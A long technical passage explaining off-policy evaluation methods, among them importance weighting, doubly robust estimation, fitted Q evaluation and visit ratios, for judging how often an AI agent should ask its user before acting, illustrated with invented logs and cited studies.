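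Self-normalizing also relies on the weights averaging one in the long run. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) shows that when they don't, the estimate stays biased however large the log is. Clipping causes this problem. With a cap of 5, the weights for always acting average 0.75, and the self-normalized estimate is 0.70, which is too high rather than too low.

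### Predicting outcomes instead

The direct method uses no weights. An analyst fits a model $\hat r(x, a)$ that predicts the outcome of each action in each context, and averages its predictions over the actions the target policy would take:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_a \pi(a \mid X_i)\,\hat r(X_i, a).$$

If the model fits a separate average for each row of the table, the direct method gives the right answers. But an ordinary linear regression with one term for the type of step and one for the action assumes that acting instead of asking changes the outcome by the same amount on both types of step. Fitted to the 1,000 records, it gives 0.73 for always acting, 0.66 for always asking and 0.70 for the mixed policy, so it ranks the worst of the three policies first. The agent acted on only 50 risky steps, so the estimated effect of acting comes mostly from routine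 steps. According to Dudík and colleagues, the direct method typically fails in this way because the analyst fits the model without regard to the target policy, so the model may be inaccurate for the actions that policy would choose.

The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's predictions and uses the weights to correct its errors:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_a \pi(a \mid X_i)\,\hat r(X_i, a) + W_i\big(Y_i - \hat r(X_i, A_i)\big)\right].$$

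The faulty regression predicts averages of 0.83 on routine steps and 0.63 on risky ones for a policy of always acting. The real averages are 0.9 and 0.3, so the predictions are about 0.07 too low and 0.33 too high. Weighting those errors gives a correction of −0.13, which brings the estimate from 0.73 back to 0.60.

Statisticians developed the idea for incomplete data, starting with Cassel, Särndal and Wretman in 1976 and Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao in 1994. Dudík and colleagues applied it to logged decisions. They proved that, if the logged policy is fixed, the bias is

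$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[(1 - \rho)\,\Delta]\big|,$$

where $\Delta$ is the error of the outcome model and $\rho$ is the true propensity divided by the one the analyst used. The bias disappears if either the model or the propensities are right. The proof treats the model as fixed in advance, which an analyst can arrange by fitting it on one part of the log and evaluating the policy on another.

If the recorded probabilities and the regression are both wrong, the doubly robust estimator may not help. Suppose the agent asked on risky steps with probability 0.9, but the log records 0.8. For the policy of always acting, IPS then gives 0.525, and the doubly robust estimator with the faulty regression gives 0.68, which is slightly further from the true value.

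| Estimator | Estimate for always acting (true value 0.60) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| IPS | 0.60 | 0.045 |
| IPS with weights capped at 5 | 0.525 | 0.032 |
| Self-normalized | 0.60 | 0.041 |
| Direct method with the faulty regression | 0.73 | 0.027 |
| Doubly robust with the faulty regression | 0.60 | 0.042 |

The direct method has the smallest standard error in the table but the largest bias, so its narrow interval is misleading. Dudík and colleagues found a similar pattern in nine public classification datasets, where they hid the results of all but one randomly chosen action per record. The direct method had a large bias, while the doubly robust estimator was unbiased and had less error than IPS. The doubly robust estimator helps less when the policies barely overlap. In Landesberg and Narayan's test, it did no better than scoring newly generated answers without weights, because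 its weighted correction mostly added noise.

### Checking the weights

An analyst can detect many mistakes before looking at any result by checking that the weights average about one for every target policy. They do in the example, but if the log had recorded a check-in probability of 0.8 instead of 0.9 for risky steps, the weights for always acting would average 0.75.

When the analyst makes the logged policy the target, the estimator should also recover that policy's own average, which is 0.685 in the example. But if the analyst takes the numerator and denominator of each weight from the same logged field, every weight is 1, and this check will pass even if the propensities are wrong. It then tests only whether the software matched outcomes to the right records. To test the propensities too, the analyst should compute the numerator from the policy's actual rule. The mistaken 0.8 in the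 log would then produce an estimate of 0.711 instead of 0.685.

In *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016), Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues ran both checks on over 100 million ad displays from the advertising company Criteo. With the logged policy as the target, the weights averaged exactly one. For a policy that picked products at random, they averaged 0.982 in ads with one product and 0.931 in ads with two, and both 99% intervals excluded one. This can happen even when the propensities are correct, because some weights can be so large and so rare that even a log of this size contains too few of them, and the average then tends to come out low. Lefortier and colleagues limited their later comparisons to ads with one product.

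Li and colleagues describe two more tests. The first compares how often the agent took an action with how often it should have, given the recorded propensities. With a recorded probability of 0.8, the agent should have asked about 400 questions on 500 risky steps, but the log has 450. The second checks the average of one divided by the propensity of the action taken, which should be about 2 when there are two actions. On the risky steps with the mistaken record, the average is about 1.6.

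All of these averages can look fine when the propensities are badly wrong. Suppose the log recorded the agent's overall rate of asking, 0.7, as the probability of asking at every step. The weights for always acting would average exactly one, and the log would pass both of Li and colleagues' tests. The estimate would be 0.80, the same misleading figure as the raw average. The error appears only if the analyst runs the checks separately for routine and risky steps.

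### Where do the propensities come from?

A conventional recommendation system may compute a probability for each option and then pick one at random according to those probabilities, so engineers only have to save the probability of the chosen option. When a language model decides whether to ask the user, there is usually no such number to save. Many models write out their reasoning first, and by the time a model has written that it should consult the user, the probability of asking is close to 1. An analyst needs the probability from before the reasoning began, which is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written.

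The most reliable solution is to make the final choice at a separate gate. The model or a classifier outputs a probability of asking, ordinary software draws a random number, and the agent asks if the number is below that probability. A simple version follows the agent's default most of the time and picks at random otherwise. If it picks at random 20% of the time and the default is to ask, the agent asks with probability 0.9, as on the risky steps. The gate should log the probability when it makes the choice, as the Microsoft system that Agarwal and colleagues describe does. Li and colleagues suggest also saving the random number generator's seed so that an auditor can reproduce the draw.

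The model shouldn't make the draw itself. Language models are biased even when they simulate coin flips, a problem that *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) tries to reduce. The gate's propensities can also be wrong if other parts of the product interfere. A company rule may force a question after the gate has chosen to act, just as editors overrode the algorithm at MSN. The model may also ask the user a question without going through the gate. And if the agent proposes the same deletion twice and the gate draws each time with probability 0.5, the user gets at least one question with probability 0.75.

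If there was no gate, an analyst can restore the saved context, run the model many times up to the decision and count how often it asks. The share is a natural estimate of the propensity, but dividing by it is risky. If the true probability of acting is 0.1, the model has a 12% chance of never acting in 20 runs, which would make the weight infinite. Astronomers have a similar problem when they rerun a program that selects objects to observe. *Confronting missing observations with probability weights* (2019) notes that the number of runs they need depends on the unknown probabilities.

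Neu and Bartók (2015), in *Importance Weighting Without Importance Weights*, found a way to avoid dividing. The analyst reruns the decision until the logged action comes up again and counts the runs, $K$. On average $K$ is exactly $1/\pi_0(A \mid X)$, so for a target policy that always acts, it can replace the weight directly. But $K$ varies a lot. In the example, using it would raise the standard error for always acting from 0.045 to 0.062, unless the analyst repeats the procedure and averages the counts. It could also take thousands of runs for a rare action. Stopping after $M$ runs limits the cost but brings back the bias of clipping, because the average count becomes

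$$\frac{1 - (1 - p)^M}{p}$$

for an action with probability $p$. With $p = 0.1$ and $M = 20$, that is 8.8 instead of 10.

Rerunning also requires the same model, instructions, tools and sampling settings as on the day of the decision, and the vendor may have retired the model since. Even an unchanged model may not give the same probabilities. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ran four small open models on identical prompts while varying what else the chip was processing. Token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 shifted much less. Commercial services have the same problem. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) recorded fluctuating probabilities from GPT-4.1 over two weeks for a one-letter prompt. Averaging over many runs evens out such fluctuations if conditions resemble those of the original decision.

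Token probabilities recomputed after the text was generated can be very inaccurate for long texts. Landesberg and Narayan included a "clone" policy with the same model and prompt as the logged one, so its weights should all have been close to 1 and its effective sample size close to 100%. With recomputed probabilities, the effective sample size was 26%. They suspect differences in how the software split the text into tokens, fluctuations in the service, or a mismatch between generating and scoring. Small errors multiply over hundreds of tokens, so they should affect a single choice between asking and acting much less. Some recent methods for language models don't use propensities. *OTROPE* matches scored outputs of the old model with unscored outputs of the new one, and *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* treats the logged policy as unknown and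 simulates the new one.

The easiest way to get propensities is to fit a model to past choices, such as a logistic regression that uses the type of command, the user's settings and the model version to predict whether the agent asked. This fails when the agent used information that the regression lacks. For example, an analyst whose log doesn't distinguish routine from risky steps would fit a propensity of 0.7 for every step and estimate 0.80 for a policy of always acting. A fitted model can also make fixed choices look random. If the agent always asks before deleting a folder that has no backup and never asks otherwise, a regression without data on backups may give a 0.6 probability of asking in both cases. Small errors matter most for rare actions, since using 0.02 when the true propensity is 0.01 halves the weight.

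### Why estimate a propensity that you already know?

Even with perfect records from a gate, fitting the propensities to the log can make the estimate more precise. In the log where the agent happened to act on 60 risky steps instead of 50, IPS with the true probability of 0.1 gives each of them a weight of 10 and produces an estimate of 0.63. If we instead use the share in this log, $60/500 = 0.12$, as the propensity, each weight is 8.33, the 60 records stand for exactly 500 steps, and the estimate is 0.60 again. The fitted propensity matches how often the agent acted in this log, so it removes the error that comes from the agent acting more or less often than expected by chance. In the example, this reduces the standard error for always acting from 0.045 to 0.035.

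Narita, Yasui and Yata (2018), in *Efficient Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback*, proved that this advantage holds generally in large samples. On 57,619 records from a Japanese advertising company, confidence intervals were 7% to 34% narrower with fitted propensities than with the true ones. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that propensities should be fitted on the same data used for the estimate, because fitting them on separate data often led to larger errors. This is to be expected if fitting helps by correcting for chance variation in a particular log.

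Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025) explain the result in another way in *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*. If the analyst fits the propensities by counting, IPS is algebraically identical to a doubly robust estimator whose outcome model consists of simple averages. However, they also show that fitted propensities add bias in small samples. If a rare type of step has 20 records and the agent acted with probability 0.1, there is a 12% chance that it never acted in any of them. Counting then gives a propensity of zero, and there is no outcome from acting to reweight.

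The gain also depends on how closely the fitted model follows the log. *Feature selection in stratification estimators of causal effects* (2022) attributes the gain to an exact cancellation that occurs when propensities are estimated by simple counting, and a regression with only a few terms may not reproduce that cancellation. In Narita and colleagues' data, the method that fitted past choices least closely brought the smallest improvement. The true propensities are still useful for checking the fit, and *On true versus estimated propensity scores for treatment effect estimation* (Herren and Hahn, 2023) shows that a modified estimator can sometimes use them to improve precision.

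## What changes when one task contains many decisions to ask or act?

An agent that skips an early question may spend the rest of the task working on the wrong thing. Suppose a user tells an agent to clean up old records in "the customer database", and two databases fit that description. At the first decision point, the agent can ask which one the user means, which takes 2 minutes, or guess, in which case it picks the wrong one 30% of the time. At the second, just before deleting anything, it can show the user its plan or go ahead. With the right database, showing the plan takes 2 minutes and going ahead costs nothing. With the wrong one, showing the plan exposes the mistake and costs 12 minutes in all, while going ahead costs 40 minutes of repairs. (All these figures are invented.)

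The logged policy asked with probability 0.5 at each of the two decision points. An analyst who scores the decisions separately calculates the target policy's average loss over the situations logged at each point, then adds the two averages.

| Target policy | Minutes lost, scoring steps separately | True minutes lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask first, then go ahead | 8 | 2 |
| Ask both times | 5.5 | 4 |
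| Guess, then ask | 3.5 | 5 |
| Never ask | 6 | 12 |

Scoring each decision separately ranks the best policy last. In the log, the agent has the wrong database at the second decision in 15% of tasks, because it guessed at the first decision in half of them. An agent that always asked at the first decision would never have the wrong database at the second, and one that never asked would have it 30% of the time. Separate scoring uses 15% for every policy, so it counts the 2 minutes the first question takes but not the repairs it prevents.

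Comparing single steps can also reveal little about how two agents differ. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that the individual actions of agents trained on multi-step tasks were not consistently better than the base model's, so it also compared the probability of whole trajectories (complete records of a task) under each model.

### Weighting whole tasks

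Importance weighting can be applied to trajectories instead of steps. Let $H_t$ be everything the agent has seen and done by decision point $t$, and let $W_t = \pi(A_t \mid H_t)/\pi_0(A_t \mid H_t)$ be the ratio for that decision. For $n$ logged tasks, the trajectory-level estimate multiplies each task's total outcome by the product of its ratios:

$$\hat V_{\text{traj}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} W_{i,t}\right)\sum_{t=1}^{T} Y_{i,t}.$$

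To evaluate the policy of never asking, the analyst gives a weight of 2 × 2 = 4 to the quarter of tasks without any questions and zero to the rest. The tasks without questions lost 12 minutes on average, so the estimate is 12 minutes, which is correct. The analyst can calculate it without knowing that there were two databases.

Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, pointed out that the weight on an outcome shouldn't depend on decisions that came after it. Their per-decision estimator uses only the ratios up to each outcome:

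$$\hat V_{\text{PD}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\prod_{k=1}^{t} W_{i,k}\right) Y_{i,t}.$$

The later ratios average one whatever happened before, so omitting them does not bias the estimate. Omitting them usually reduces the variance, but Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) found in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that this isn't guaranteed.

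### How quickly does the usable data run out?

Suppose the logged policy asks with probability 0.5 at every decision point and the target policy asks with probability 0.4. The ratio is 0.8 when the agent asked and 1.2 when it acted. Its average is 1 and its average square is $0.5 \times 0.8^2 + 0.5 \times 1.2^2 = 1.04$. When the ratios at different steps are independent, as they are here, these averages multiply:

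$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T} W_t\Big)^2\right] = \left(\mathbb{E}[W_1^2]\right)^T.$$

*Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such weights across the sciences, gives the same formula. In a large log, the effective sample size is roughly the number of tasks divided by this quantity.

| Target probability of asking | Mean squared weight per step | Left after 5 steps | Left after 20 steps | Left after 100 steps |
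|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.04 | 82% | 46% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 1.36 | 21% | 1 part in 470 | 1 part in 23 trillion |
| 0 | 2 | 3% | 1 part in a million | 1 part in 10³⁰ |

If the target policy asks with probability 0.2 at each decision, a log of 10,000 tasks with 20 decisions each is about as informative as 21 tasks run under that policy. The target policy would ask four questions or fewer in 63% of tasks, but only about 60 of the 10,000 logged tasks have so few. A typical logged task has ten questions and gets a weight of about 0.01, while a task with no questions would get a weight of about 12,000.

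Liu, Tang and colleagues named this problem the "curse of horizon" in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018). They note that self-normalized weights often reduce the variance but can't remove the exponential growth in general. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) reports that, under some additional assumptions, the variance also grows at least exponentially with the number of steps. Some methods for training language models reduce the variance of such products by adjusting them for length. But Chen and colleagues point out that this changes the weights, so an estimate that uses them may no longer be of the target policy's value.

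### Working backward from the last decision

Fitted Q evaluation uses predictions instead of the weights. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) introduced it in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* to check whether a new policy meets safety constraints before anyone runs it. The method estimates $Q_t(s, a)$, the expected total outcome from step $t$ onward if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the target policy. The state $S_t$ is whatever description of the situation the analyst gives the model.

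For tasks of fixed length, *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) describes a version that starts at the end:

1. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome of the last decision from the state and the action.
2. For each logged task, use that regression to predict what the target policy would get at the last decision, averaging over its probabilities of asking and acting.
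3. Go back one decision. Add the prediction to the outcome logged at that step, and fit a new regression to the sum.
4. Repeat until the first decision, then average the predictions over the starting situations.

As a formula, each regression estimates

$$\hat Q_t(s,a) \approx \mathbb{E}\Big[Y_t + \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid S_{t+1})\,\hat Q_{t+1}(S_{t+1}, a') \;\Big|\; S_t = s, A_t = a\Big].$$

In the database example, fitted Q evaluation can estimate the time lost under a policy of never asking. The regression for the last decision estimates that going ahead loses 0 minutes with the right database and 40 with the wrong one. Guessing at the first decision leads to the wrong database 30% of the time, so the predicted loss is 12 minutes. This method uses more of the log than trajectory weighting, which uses only the 250 of 1,000 tasks without questions. Fitted Q evaluation estimates the time lost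 by going ahead from all 500 tasks where the agent went ahead at the second decision, including those where it asked at the first. It estimates how often guesses fail from all 500 tasks where the agent guessed.

However, if the recorded state doesn't include which database the agent is using, the last regression gives 6 minutes for going ahead, and the final estimate for never asking is also 6, which is the same error as scoring the steps separately. The regressions can also be badly wrong about situations that are rare in the log. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used fitted Q evaluation to score 20 policies on each of 32 tasks, and the average correlation between the estimates and the policies' actual results was 0.01. Adding a penalty for overoptimistic predictions raised the average correlation to 0.37.

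Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the doubly robust estimator to sequences. It also works backward, but corrects each prediction with what happened in the logged task:

$$\hat V_t = \sum_a \pi(a \mid S_t)\,\hat Q_t(S_t, a) + W_t\big(Y_t + \hat V_{t+1} - \hat Q_t(S_t, A_t)\big).$$

The calculation starts with $\hat V_{T+1} = 0$, and the final estimate is the average of $\hat V_1$ over all tasks. As with a single decision, correct propensities make up for a wrong $\hat Q$. With the faulty regression that ignores the database, the estimate for never asking is 12 minutes instead of 6. But the correction is noisy. Estimates for individual tasks range from −18 minutes, when the agent went ahead on a right guess, to 142, when it went ahead on a wrong one. The ratios still multiply from step to step, so better predictions shrink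 the errors that the weights amplify, but not the weights themselves.

### Weighting by how often each situation comes up

The method of Liu and colleagues avoids the product. Instead of asking how likely a whole sequence of decisions is under each policy, the analyst asks how often each policy leads to a given state. If $d_\pi(s)$ is the share of steps that the target policy spends in state $s$, and $d_{\pi_0}(s)$ is the same share for the logged policy, the average outcome per step is

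$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[\frac{d_\pi(S)}{d_{\pi_0}(S)}\cdot\frac{\pi(A \mid S)}{\pi_0(A \mid S)}\;Y\right].$$

The estimate weights each record by only two ratios, however long the process runs. The first compares how often the two policies reach the record's state, and the second compares how likely they are to take its action in that state. In one example, positions form a ring, and the logged policy mostly moves clockwise while the target policy mostly moves counterclockwise. The product of the action ratios over a long walk varies enormously. But both policies visit every position equally often, so the first ratio is 1 and the weight is just the ratio for the record's own move.

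Nobody has seen the target policy run, so its visits to each state are unknown. Liu and colleagues infer them from a balance condition. Let $w(s)$ be the ratio of the target policy's visits to state $s$ to the logged policy's visits. Over all logged steps that led into a state $s'$, the average of $w(s)$ times the action ratio must equal $w(s')$. At the second decision in the database example, every logged arrival at the wrong database came from a guess. A policy of never asking guesses twice as often as the logged policy, so the wrong database gets a weight of 2. In a realistic log, the exact situation may occur only once, so Liu and colleagues fit $w$ by minimizing the worst imbalance over a family of functions of the state.

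They developed this weighting for processes that continue indefinitely, but most agent tasks end. Chen and colleagues add that it addresses long-run averages, so it can't generally replace trajectory weights for estimating, for example, how likely an agent is to lose a file at some point during a task. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) combines the visit ratios with a prediction of later outcomes, and the resulting estimate is accurate if either the ratios or the prediction is accurate.

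### What does the recorded state have to contain?

The methods that avoid long products do so by treating different histories as the same situation. This is safe only under the Markov assumption that the recorded state includes everything in the history that affects what happens next.

| Method | What it assumes about the record | What goes wrong in long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory or per-decision weights | The propensities are correct given the history | Few tasks carry nearly all the weight |
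| Fitted Q evaluation | The state is complete, and the regressions fit | Errors carry back from later steps |
| Sequential doubly robust | The propensities are correct, and predictions are good enough to limit the noise | The weights amplify whatever the predictions miss |
| Visit ratios | The state is complete, and the logged policy reaches every state the target policy would | The ratios are hard to estimate when most states are unique |

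A coding agent's history can include thousands of lines of code, error messages and instructions, and a detail from the beginning may matter at the end. An analyst could treat the entire history as the state, which makes the Markov assumption true, but then almost every state is unique. Even without the text, 19 earlier decisions to ask or act can produce 524,288 different histories. Jiang and Li prove that when the state is the entire history, the variance of any unbiased estimator has a lower bound that contains the squared products of the ratios, which even perfect predictions can't remove.

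Zhang and Jiang (2025), in *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs*, studied target policies that depend on the history, such as a rule to ask after three failed attempts. They proved a limit for all methods that consult the target policy only on histories in the log, including importance weighting, fitted Q evaluation and visit ratios. To guarantee an accurate estimate for history-dependent policies in general, these methods need an amount of data that grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the task and the paper's measures of how informative the log is. Guarantees do exist if the logging and target policies both depend only on the current observation and the log is varied enough, so a rule like "ask before every deletion" may be easier to evaluate. A method that learns a model of the environment and runs the target policy inside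 it can also avoid the limit in some settings.

The practical alternative is to summarize the history in a few fields, such as the type of command, whether the tests pass, whether the user has confirmed the goal and how many questions they have already answered. The number of questions matters because someone who has answered ten may read the eleventh less carefully. Fatigue that lasts into the next task is a separate problem. Automatic summaries can lose important details. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* warns that a standard text encoder may give nearly the same representation to two observations that differ only in a negation, such as "the backup succeeded" and "the backup did not succeed".

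### Can a narrower question keep more of the data?

A company can avoid much of the problem by changing only the gate that decides whether to ask. Suppose the model writes a proposed command with probability $p(C_t \mid H_t)$ and the gate then asks or acts. If the model stays fixed, its part of the ratio cancels:

$$\frac{p(C_t \mid H_t)\,\pi(A_t \mid H_t, C_t)}{p(C_t \mid H_t)\,\pi_0(A_t \mid H_t, C_t)} = \frac{\pi(A_t \mid H_t, C_t)}{\pi_0(A_t \mid H_t, C_t)}.$$

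The analyst then has one ratio of two simple probabilities per decision, instead of ratios for hundreds of words. The estimate covers the effect of a different gate, but not of retraining the model to ask less or giving it new instructions, because those changes would also alter the commands.

Having the policies differ at fewer decisions also helps. In the table below, each task has 20 decision points, and the target policy lowers the probability of asking from 0.5 to 0.2 wherever it applies.

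| What changes | Ratios per weight | Effective sample left | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 decisions | 20 | 0.2% | What if the agent asked less throughout the task? |
| Only deletions, two per task | 2 | 54% | What if it asked less before deletions? |
| One choice for each of three phases | 3 | 40% | What if it more often went through a whole phase without asking? |
| The first five decisions, with outcomes counted up to then | 5 | 21% | What would happen early in the task? |
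| One decision, followed by the logged policy | 1 | 74% | What if it asked less at this point only? |

Grouping steps into phases, such as planning, editing and testing, gives the figure in the table only if the logged system's gate made one random choice per phase. If it made 20 separate choices, grouping them afterward doesn't give that figure. Counting outcomes only up to the fifth decision favors acting without asking, because repairs often come later and aren't counted. Changing a single decision keeps the most data and still allows everything that happens afterward to be counted, but the answer depends on the logged policy. In the database example, asking first saves 5.5 minutes if the agent then follows the logged policy, and 10 minutes if it never asks again.

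*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) is the closest application to a deployed language-model agent, and it addresses the narrowest of these questions. Ozolcer and Bae treated each turn as a separate decision and stated that they were not claiming to estimate the value of a policy over a whole conversation. They kept the text model fixed and evaluated only two choices per turn, which tool to use and whether to answer briefly or in detail. They had 280 rated turns from seven students and estimated the propensities from the log.

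Ozolcer and Bae estimated that always using a tool would give the highest total score, 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524), compared with 0.044 for never using one. But never using a tool scored higher on both user satisfaction and the objective score when they reported these separately, so the ranking depends on how they weighted the parts of the total for different users. They also estimated that constant tool use would harm users with low health literacy and high self-confidence. With seven people in four groups, at least one group had no more than one member, so these group results are best treated as hypotheses.

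### Which estimators do best in tests?

In *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (NeurIPS 2021), Voloshin, Le and colleagues compared 33 estimators in eight simulated environments, including grid worlds, a car that has to climb a hill and an Atari racing game. Tasks lasted from 2 to 1,000 steps. In each experiment, they recorded data under one policy, used it to estimate the value of another, and checked the estimate against 10,000 runs of the second policy.

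No estimator was best in every condition. The most successful was MAGIC, which combines fitted Q evaluation with the doubly robust correction and adjusts how much of a task each one handles. It came within 10% of the best result in 30% of conditions, compared with 23.7% for fitted Q evaluation alone and 19% for visit ratios. Fitted Q evaluation did best with little data, while the weighted corrections helped when there was plenty of data or when the recorded state left out important information. An agent's log most closely resembles the case with missing information, but the tests of that case used tasks of at most eight steps. In the racing game, with 1,000 steps and high-dimensional images, none of the prediction-based methods convincingly beat the plain average of the logged results.

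Voloshin and colleagues also found that long tasks reduced accuracy less than large differences between policies did. They measured the mismatch as the largest possible ratio at one step, raised to the power of the number of steps. Starting from short tasks and similar policies, they found that lengthening the tasks made the estimates about 10 times less accurate, while increasing the mismatch by the same amount through more different policies made them about 100 times less accurate. The earlier arithmetic shows the same pattern. By their measure, a target of 0.2 over 20 steps is about as far from the logged policy as a target of 0.4 over 52 steps, but the first leaves 0.2% of the effective sample and the second leaves 13%.

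Tasks in a log also vary in length, and the check-in policy can affect how long they last. Voloshin and colleagues note that estimators built for a fixed number of steps then require shorter tasks to be padded, for example by adding empty steps with no reward after a task ends.

Results for language-model agents are worse. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* tested five older estimators on question answering, science experiments, household tasks and online shopping, all in simulated or benchmark environments. The table shows the rank correlation between estimated and actual results, averaged over six settings, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation.

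| Estimator | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Trajectory weights | −0.61 |
| Self-normalized trajectory weights | +0.48 |
| Direct method | −0.07 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | +0.10 |
| Sequential doubly robust | −0.15 |

These figures are rough because most settings had only five policies to rank. The relatively good score for self-normalized weights is also misleading, because a single trajectory often received nearly all the weight and some of the positive correlations came from numbers too small for the computer to represent.

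A gate that only asks or acts should be easier to evaluate. In these tests, the policies differed in the text they wrote, and a trajectory could be up to about 10¹⁵ times more likely under one than under the other. For 20 gate decisions with a target of 0.2, the largest possible weight is about 12,000. Fitted Q evaluation also needed a probability for every possible action, which the language models didn't provide. The test therefore assumed that the agent usually took the action with the highest predicted value, whatever the model would have done. A gate provides the probabilities of both asking and acting, so evaluating a check-in policy wouldn't require that assumption.

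## What can be concluded when the log never shows the alternative?

Every method described so far needs at least a few records in which the agent did what the target policy would do. In the invented log of 1,000 decision points, the agent acted without asking on 50 of the 500 risky steps, and half of the estimate for the policy of always acting depended on those 50 records. If the company had made the agent ask before every risky step and left everything else the same, the log would contain nothing about what happens when the agent takes a risky step without asking.

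Acting on routine steps succeeds 90% of the time, which contributes 0.45 to the value of always acting. Acting on risky steps could succeed anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time, which contributes between 0 and 0.50. The log is therefore consistent with any value from 0.45 to 0.95. Always asking has a value of 0.65, so always acting could be up to 0.20 worse or up to 0.30 better. The true value in the example is 0.60, but the usual estimators produce a single number even though this log doesn't contain enough information to determine it.

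| Method | Estimate for always acting | What it assumes about acting on risky steps |
|---|---|---|
| IPS | 0.45 | It never succeeds |
| Self-normalized | 0.90 | It succeeds as often as on routine steps |
| Direct method with the linear regression | 0.85 | It beats asking by 0.2, as on routine steps |
| Doubly robust with the same regression | 0.85 | The same, since no record can correct the regression |

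If the company counts failures instead of successes, IPS estimates that always acting would fail on 5% of steps, when the true figure is 40%.

Support, or overlap, is the condition that $\pi_0(a \mid x) > 0$ whenever $\pi(a \mid x) > 0$. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) uses the term "deficient support" when this fails. The condition runs in one direction only, so a log from an agent that always asked is enough to evaluate a policy of always asking. Tamano (2025), in *DOLCE*, defines the unsupported actions in a context as

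$$\mathcal{U}(x) = \{a : \pi(a \mid x) > 0,\ \pi_0(a \mid x) = 0\}.$$

The bias of IPS depends on how often the target policy would take actions the log never shows, and the bias of the doubly robust estimator depends on the outcome model's error on those actions. In the example, the outcome model predicts a success rate of 0.8 for acting on risky steps, when the true rate is 0.3. That error affects half of all steps, so the estimate is 0.25 too high.

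Tamano's own method uses weights from an earlier moment, before the agent reached the situation where it always asks. Suppose that one step earlier, nothing indicated whether the next step would be routine or risky. From that point the agent acted 25% of the time, so each of the 250 records where it acted gets a weight of 4. These weights average one and pass the usual check, but with the same regression the estimate is still 0.85. The method is unbiased if the regression's error doesn't vary with the current situation once the earlier situation and the action are fixed. That condition fails here because the error is zero on routine steps and 0.5 on risky ones. Some assumption has to replace the missing outcomes, and we can't use the log to check whether it is true.

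### Never, or hardly ever?

Overlap is weak when the logged policy took the action, but very rarely. If the agent had acted on 1% of risky steps, the log would contain about five records of it doing so, each with a weight of 100. IPS would be unbiased, but the effective sample size would be about 20 and the 95% interval roughly 0.60 ± 0.24, almost as wide as the range from 0.45 to 0.95 left by a strict rule. With 100,000 steps, the interval would shrink to about ±0.02, but the range under a strict rule would still be 0.5 wide.

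Bonvini, McClean and colleagues argue in *Incremental causal effects* (2021) that high variance is an appropriate signal when one of the scenarios being compared hardly ever occurs, and that a regression reduces that variance only by adding bias.

Counting records may not be enough to tell weak overlap from no support. If the agent acts on one risky step in 1,000, a log of 500 risky steps has a 61% chance of containing no such action. A log with no such action is consistent with any probability from zero to about 0.6%. The analyst should read the rule itself, or the probabilities that a gate recorded.

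In long tasks, some sequences of decisions may never appear in the log. Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, calculates that a trial with ten randomized yes-or-no treatments in a row would need nearly 12,000 patients to have less than a 1% chance of missing any of the 1,024 possible sequences.

### Where do the gaps in an agent's log come from?

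Companies create some gaps in the log on purpose. An employer might use an "ask" rule in Anthropic's Claude Code to make the agent ask before irreversible actions, such as publishing a software package. The employer's logs would then never show the agent publishing a package without asking. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. Anthropic notes that a user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

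The log of an unattended run may contain no check-ins at all, because nobody is there to answer them. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, recent versions start such runs in Manual mode unless someone has chosen another mode. They then deny any call that needs approval, unless the developer has set up a way to approve it.

If an agent asks the user only when it estimates the risk at 0.2 or more, the log contains no actions taken without asking at or above that threshold, and no questions below it. For a tool that the company added yesterday, the log has no records of either kind. *CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example from medicine, in which a hospital has never prescribed a new drug, so no off-policy evaluation (OPE) method can reliably evaluate a policy that recommends it.

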